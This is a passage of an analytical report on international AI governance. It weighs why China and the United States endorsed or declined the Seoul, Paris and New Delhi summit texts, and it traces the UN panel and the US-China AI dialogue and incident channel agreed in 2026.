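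In *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), Fu says that China set up the network with government support and that it is "equivalent" to the safety institutes abroad. She says China chose a network over a single research institute so that the many ministries, institutions and companies already working on AI safety could take part. The network therefore gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. But unlike Britain's institute, it is not a government laboratory with its own mandate to test models, and CSIS noted that it does not work in quite the same way as the British and American bodies.

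### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, used his Paris speech to promote the United Nations as an "inclusive, transparent and effective platform" for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution establishing the two UN bodies mentioned in the Statement, which gave the United States and China a chance to act on the positions they had taken in Paris. One was a panel of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who would assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The other was a yearly dialogue among governments and others, to be held in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

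China supported both bodies in its action plan on global AI governance, published at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The United States did not block the August resolution, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

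## Which explanations for the change of places fit the evidence?

The change of government in Washington best explains why the United States endorsed the Seoul texts but not the Paris Statement. China had the same leaders and the same stated AI policy at both summits, so its change needs another explanation. The difference between the texts fits China's record best, although no Chinese official has said that the wording was decisive. France's treatment of China as a leading guest may also have helped. Less evidence supports the idea that China signed to benefit from Washington's refusal.

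### A new government in Washington

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. Herbie Bradley argued before the summit that signing its statement would not serve the new administration. The administration's later vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel fits that view.

In the Seoul texts and the UN resolution on AI and sustainable development, the Biden administration had accepted much of the language its successor reportedly disliked. Biden's officials would probably have signed the Paris Statement, perhaps after asking for a stronger passage on safety.

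Britain's refusal to sign in Paris is the main reason to doubt that the change of administration explains the American refusal. Britain had also changed government since Seoul, but Keir Starmer's ministers did not share the Trump administration's reported dislike of words such as "sustainable". A Biden administration that cared about frontier AI might have shared their complaint about national security. Still, Britain's case shows only that a government could refuse for other reasons. Biden's record makes it hard to imagine his officials raising the American objections that the press reported.

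### The wording

CSIS linked the American refusal to sign the Paris Statement to its wording. The shift from risk thresholds and testing at Seoul to access, development and the UN in Paris could also have made the text easier for China to accept.

| Subject | Seoul texts | Paris Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Leaders' Declaration: cooperation to protect and promote them | AI should be "human rights based" |
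| G7 Hiroshima Process | Leaders' Declaration: continued support for its code of conduct | Named among existing initiatives |
| Democratic values | Leaders' Declaration | Absent |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Ministerial Statement: plan to develop proposals | Absent |
| External evaluations | Ministerial Statement: an "increasing role" for governments | Absent |
| AI safety institutes | Statement of Intent and Ministerial Statement | Absent |

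China signed the Paris Statement, which refers to human rights and the Hiroshima Process, so those references alone cannot explain its absence from the Seoul list. Nor can the phrase "democratic values", which appears only in the leaders' Declaration. China was not invited to the session that produced the Declaration and could have endorsed only the ministers' text.

The remaining possible explanations are thresholds, external evaluations and safety institutes. China had already accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul ministers went further by giving governments a role in setting thresholds and promoting tests, and much of this cooperation ran through AI safety institutes. China had no counterpart to those institutes until it introduced one in Paris nine months later, so in May 2024 it would have endorsed a form of cooperation in which it had no obvious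 place.

This objection is plausible, but the comparison cannot show that China held it. China would also have been missing from the list if its delegation had no instructions from Beijing to agree. Governments also judge a text as a whole, and China may have changed its mind about a clause between May and February. The comparison does rule out the simpler claim that China never endorses a summit text that mentions human rights or the work of the G7.

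The same exercise gives a different result for the United States. Both the Seoul and the Paris texts mention inclusivity and international cooperation, so the wording cannot explain the American change by itself. The change also depended on a new government, which objected to phrases the previous one had accepted.

### The setting

China had a smaller role at Seoul than in Paris. At Seoul it could join only the ministers' session, while in Paris Macron received Xi's special representative and a single political statement was open to all the governments present. This difference fits the warning in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that China might lose interest if it felt shut out.

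The timing gives this explanation some support. In May 2024, two weeks before the Seoul summit, China told France it was willing to take part in the Paris summit. Nobody could have known then what the Statement would say or who would be governing the United States. China therefore had a reason to favour the French summit that was unrelated to either, although its willingness to attend did not commit it to signing the Statement.

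Bletchley is a counterexample to the idea that China withholds its endorsement when it is excluded from part of a summit. Britain kept China out of the second day there, and China still endorsed the ministers' text. China did so before the smaller group met, but there is no evidence that the order mattered to Beijing. The rank of China's envoy in Paris is not strong evidence either, because governments tend to send senior people to summits whose outcome they expect to like.

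China's long-standing dislike of exclusive groups cannot on its own explain why it endorsed some texts and not others, because the complaint has stayed the same for three years. On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a China News Service report. The Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same language in October 2023, two weeks before China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

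### Signing what Washington refused

By signing in Paris, China sided with 57 other countries while the United States stood apart. Bill Drexel relayed a complaint from American diplomats that China puts its rivalry with the United States first. If that is right, we would expect China to have considered this contrast when deciding whether to sign. It could have done so beforehand, since the organisers already expected the United States to refuse.

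This shows that China had something to gain, but not that it signed for that reason. The gain may have made the decision easier, but China had enough reason to sign whatever the United States did, because the Statement praised the UN, supported open models and required nothing specific of it. China had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, when there was no such contrast to exploit.

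### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. China was largely absent from the meeting, which fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, but it endorsed the final declaration, as did the United States and Britain.

The New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, including wider access to computing power and data, skills, AI for science, energy efficiency, and secure and trusted AI. It adds voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. It contains no concrete commitments by governments, such as to test models, set risk thresholds or change laws.

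As in Paris, sources differ on the number of endorsers. The Indian government announced 88, counting both countries and international organisations, while news agencies reported 86 countries. Later totals exceed 90 because more governments joined after the summit.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, led the American delegation to the New Delhi summit, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government still endorsed the declaration, so the Trump administration was not opposed in principle to summit texts, or even to texts about sharing AI's benefits. It could tolerate those themes in a document built around voluntary projects. This fits the report that the Americans had objected to multilateral governance in Paris. The host may also have mattered. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, during the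 summit, so Washington had its own reasons to help the Indian government make the event a success.

The New Delhi summit weakens two of the explanations for China's choices. China endorsed the text there without sending a prominent envoy, so a place of honour was not a condition of its support. The United States endorsed the text too, so China was not taking advantage of an American refusal. The explanation based on wording still fits the evidence. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, none of which gave governments a shared task of defining unacceptable risk, but not the Seoul ministerial statement, which did. However, four summits are a small sample, and many other things changed between them.

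Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### From summits to bilateral talks

The positions the United States and China took at the summits have been a poor guide to what they would discuss with each other in private. They held the Geneva talks a week before China declined to endorse the ministers' text at Seoul. Six months after Seoul, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration, which had refused to sign the Paris Statement, started a new AI dialogue with China in 2026.

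Zhu (2026) reported in the China Daily article *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, supported putting AI on that summit's agenda. It argued that Chinese models would soon match American ones at finding weaknesses in software, and that a model could be misused to cause catastrophe wherever it was built. It acknowledged that former US officials were sceptical of such dialogues.

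The Geneva talks had given them some reason for doubt. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and says the conversation drifted towards politics and trade as a result. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to different aims. China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had with climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

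In 2026 the two governments worked on AI alongside trade. Their teams discussed AI during economic consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and both governments announced the AI dialogue and the reporting channel over the following two days.

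#### Two versions of one agreement

The American terms come from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both, which are similar enough to suggest that the governments negotiated them together.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
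|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel | The same |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title for the talks does not limit them to machines that surpass humans. Berkowitz noted that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government did not use the term in its own version, and neither did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

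Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or how much each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives some idea of what Chinese participants wanted. It reported that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report,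 how quickly, and what to do if one side failed to report.

These are close to the questions the ministers discussed at Seoul, and the American list also overlapped with the Seoul text. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state-linked commentary is not government policy, and models had become far more capable since 2024. But if Chinese officials were ready to discuss severe risk directly with Washington, China probably didn't decline to endorse the Seoul text because of its subject. It more likely objected to who would define such risks and through which institutions.

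China did not give up its preference for the UN in exchange for the dialogue. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun stressed the UN's central role and, in the same answer, said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further, saying the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This aim is ambitious because the US government rejects global governance of AI.

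#### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Her answer suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which had led the Chinese side at Geneva, was not in charge this time.

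Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may count it as the promised exchange. But the official Chinese account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. By contrast, the Chinese Commerce Ministry gave the date and format of the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

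The presidents reached an understanding in their conversation, but the two governments described it differently. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account mentions no military agreement, only a broader statement by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Without a joint text, the safer reading is that the leaders agreed on a principle and left its scope open.

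Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. His position on global rules had not changed since Paris. He would discuss AI risks with Xi but not accept rules written by a wider group of governments.

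The dispute over chips did not ease either. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
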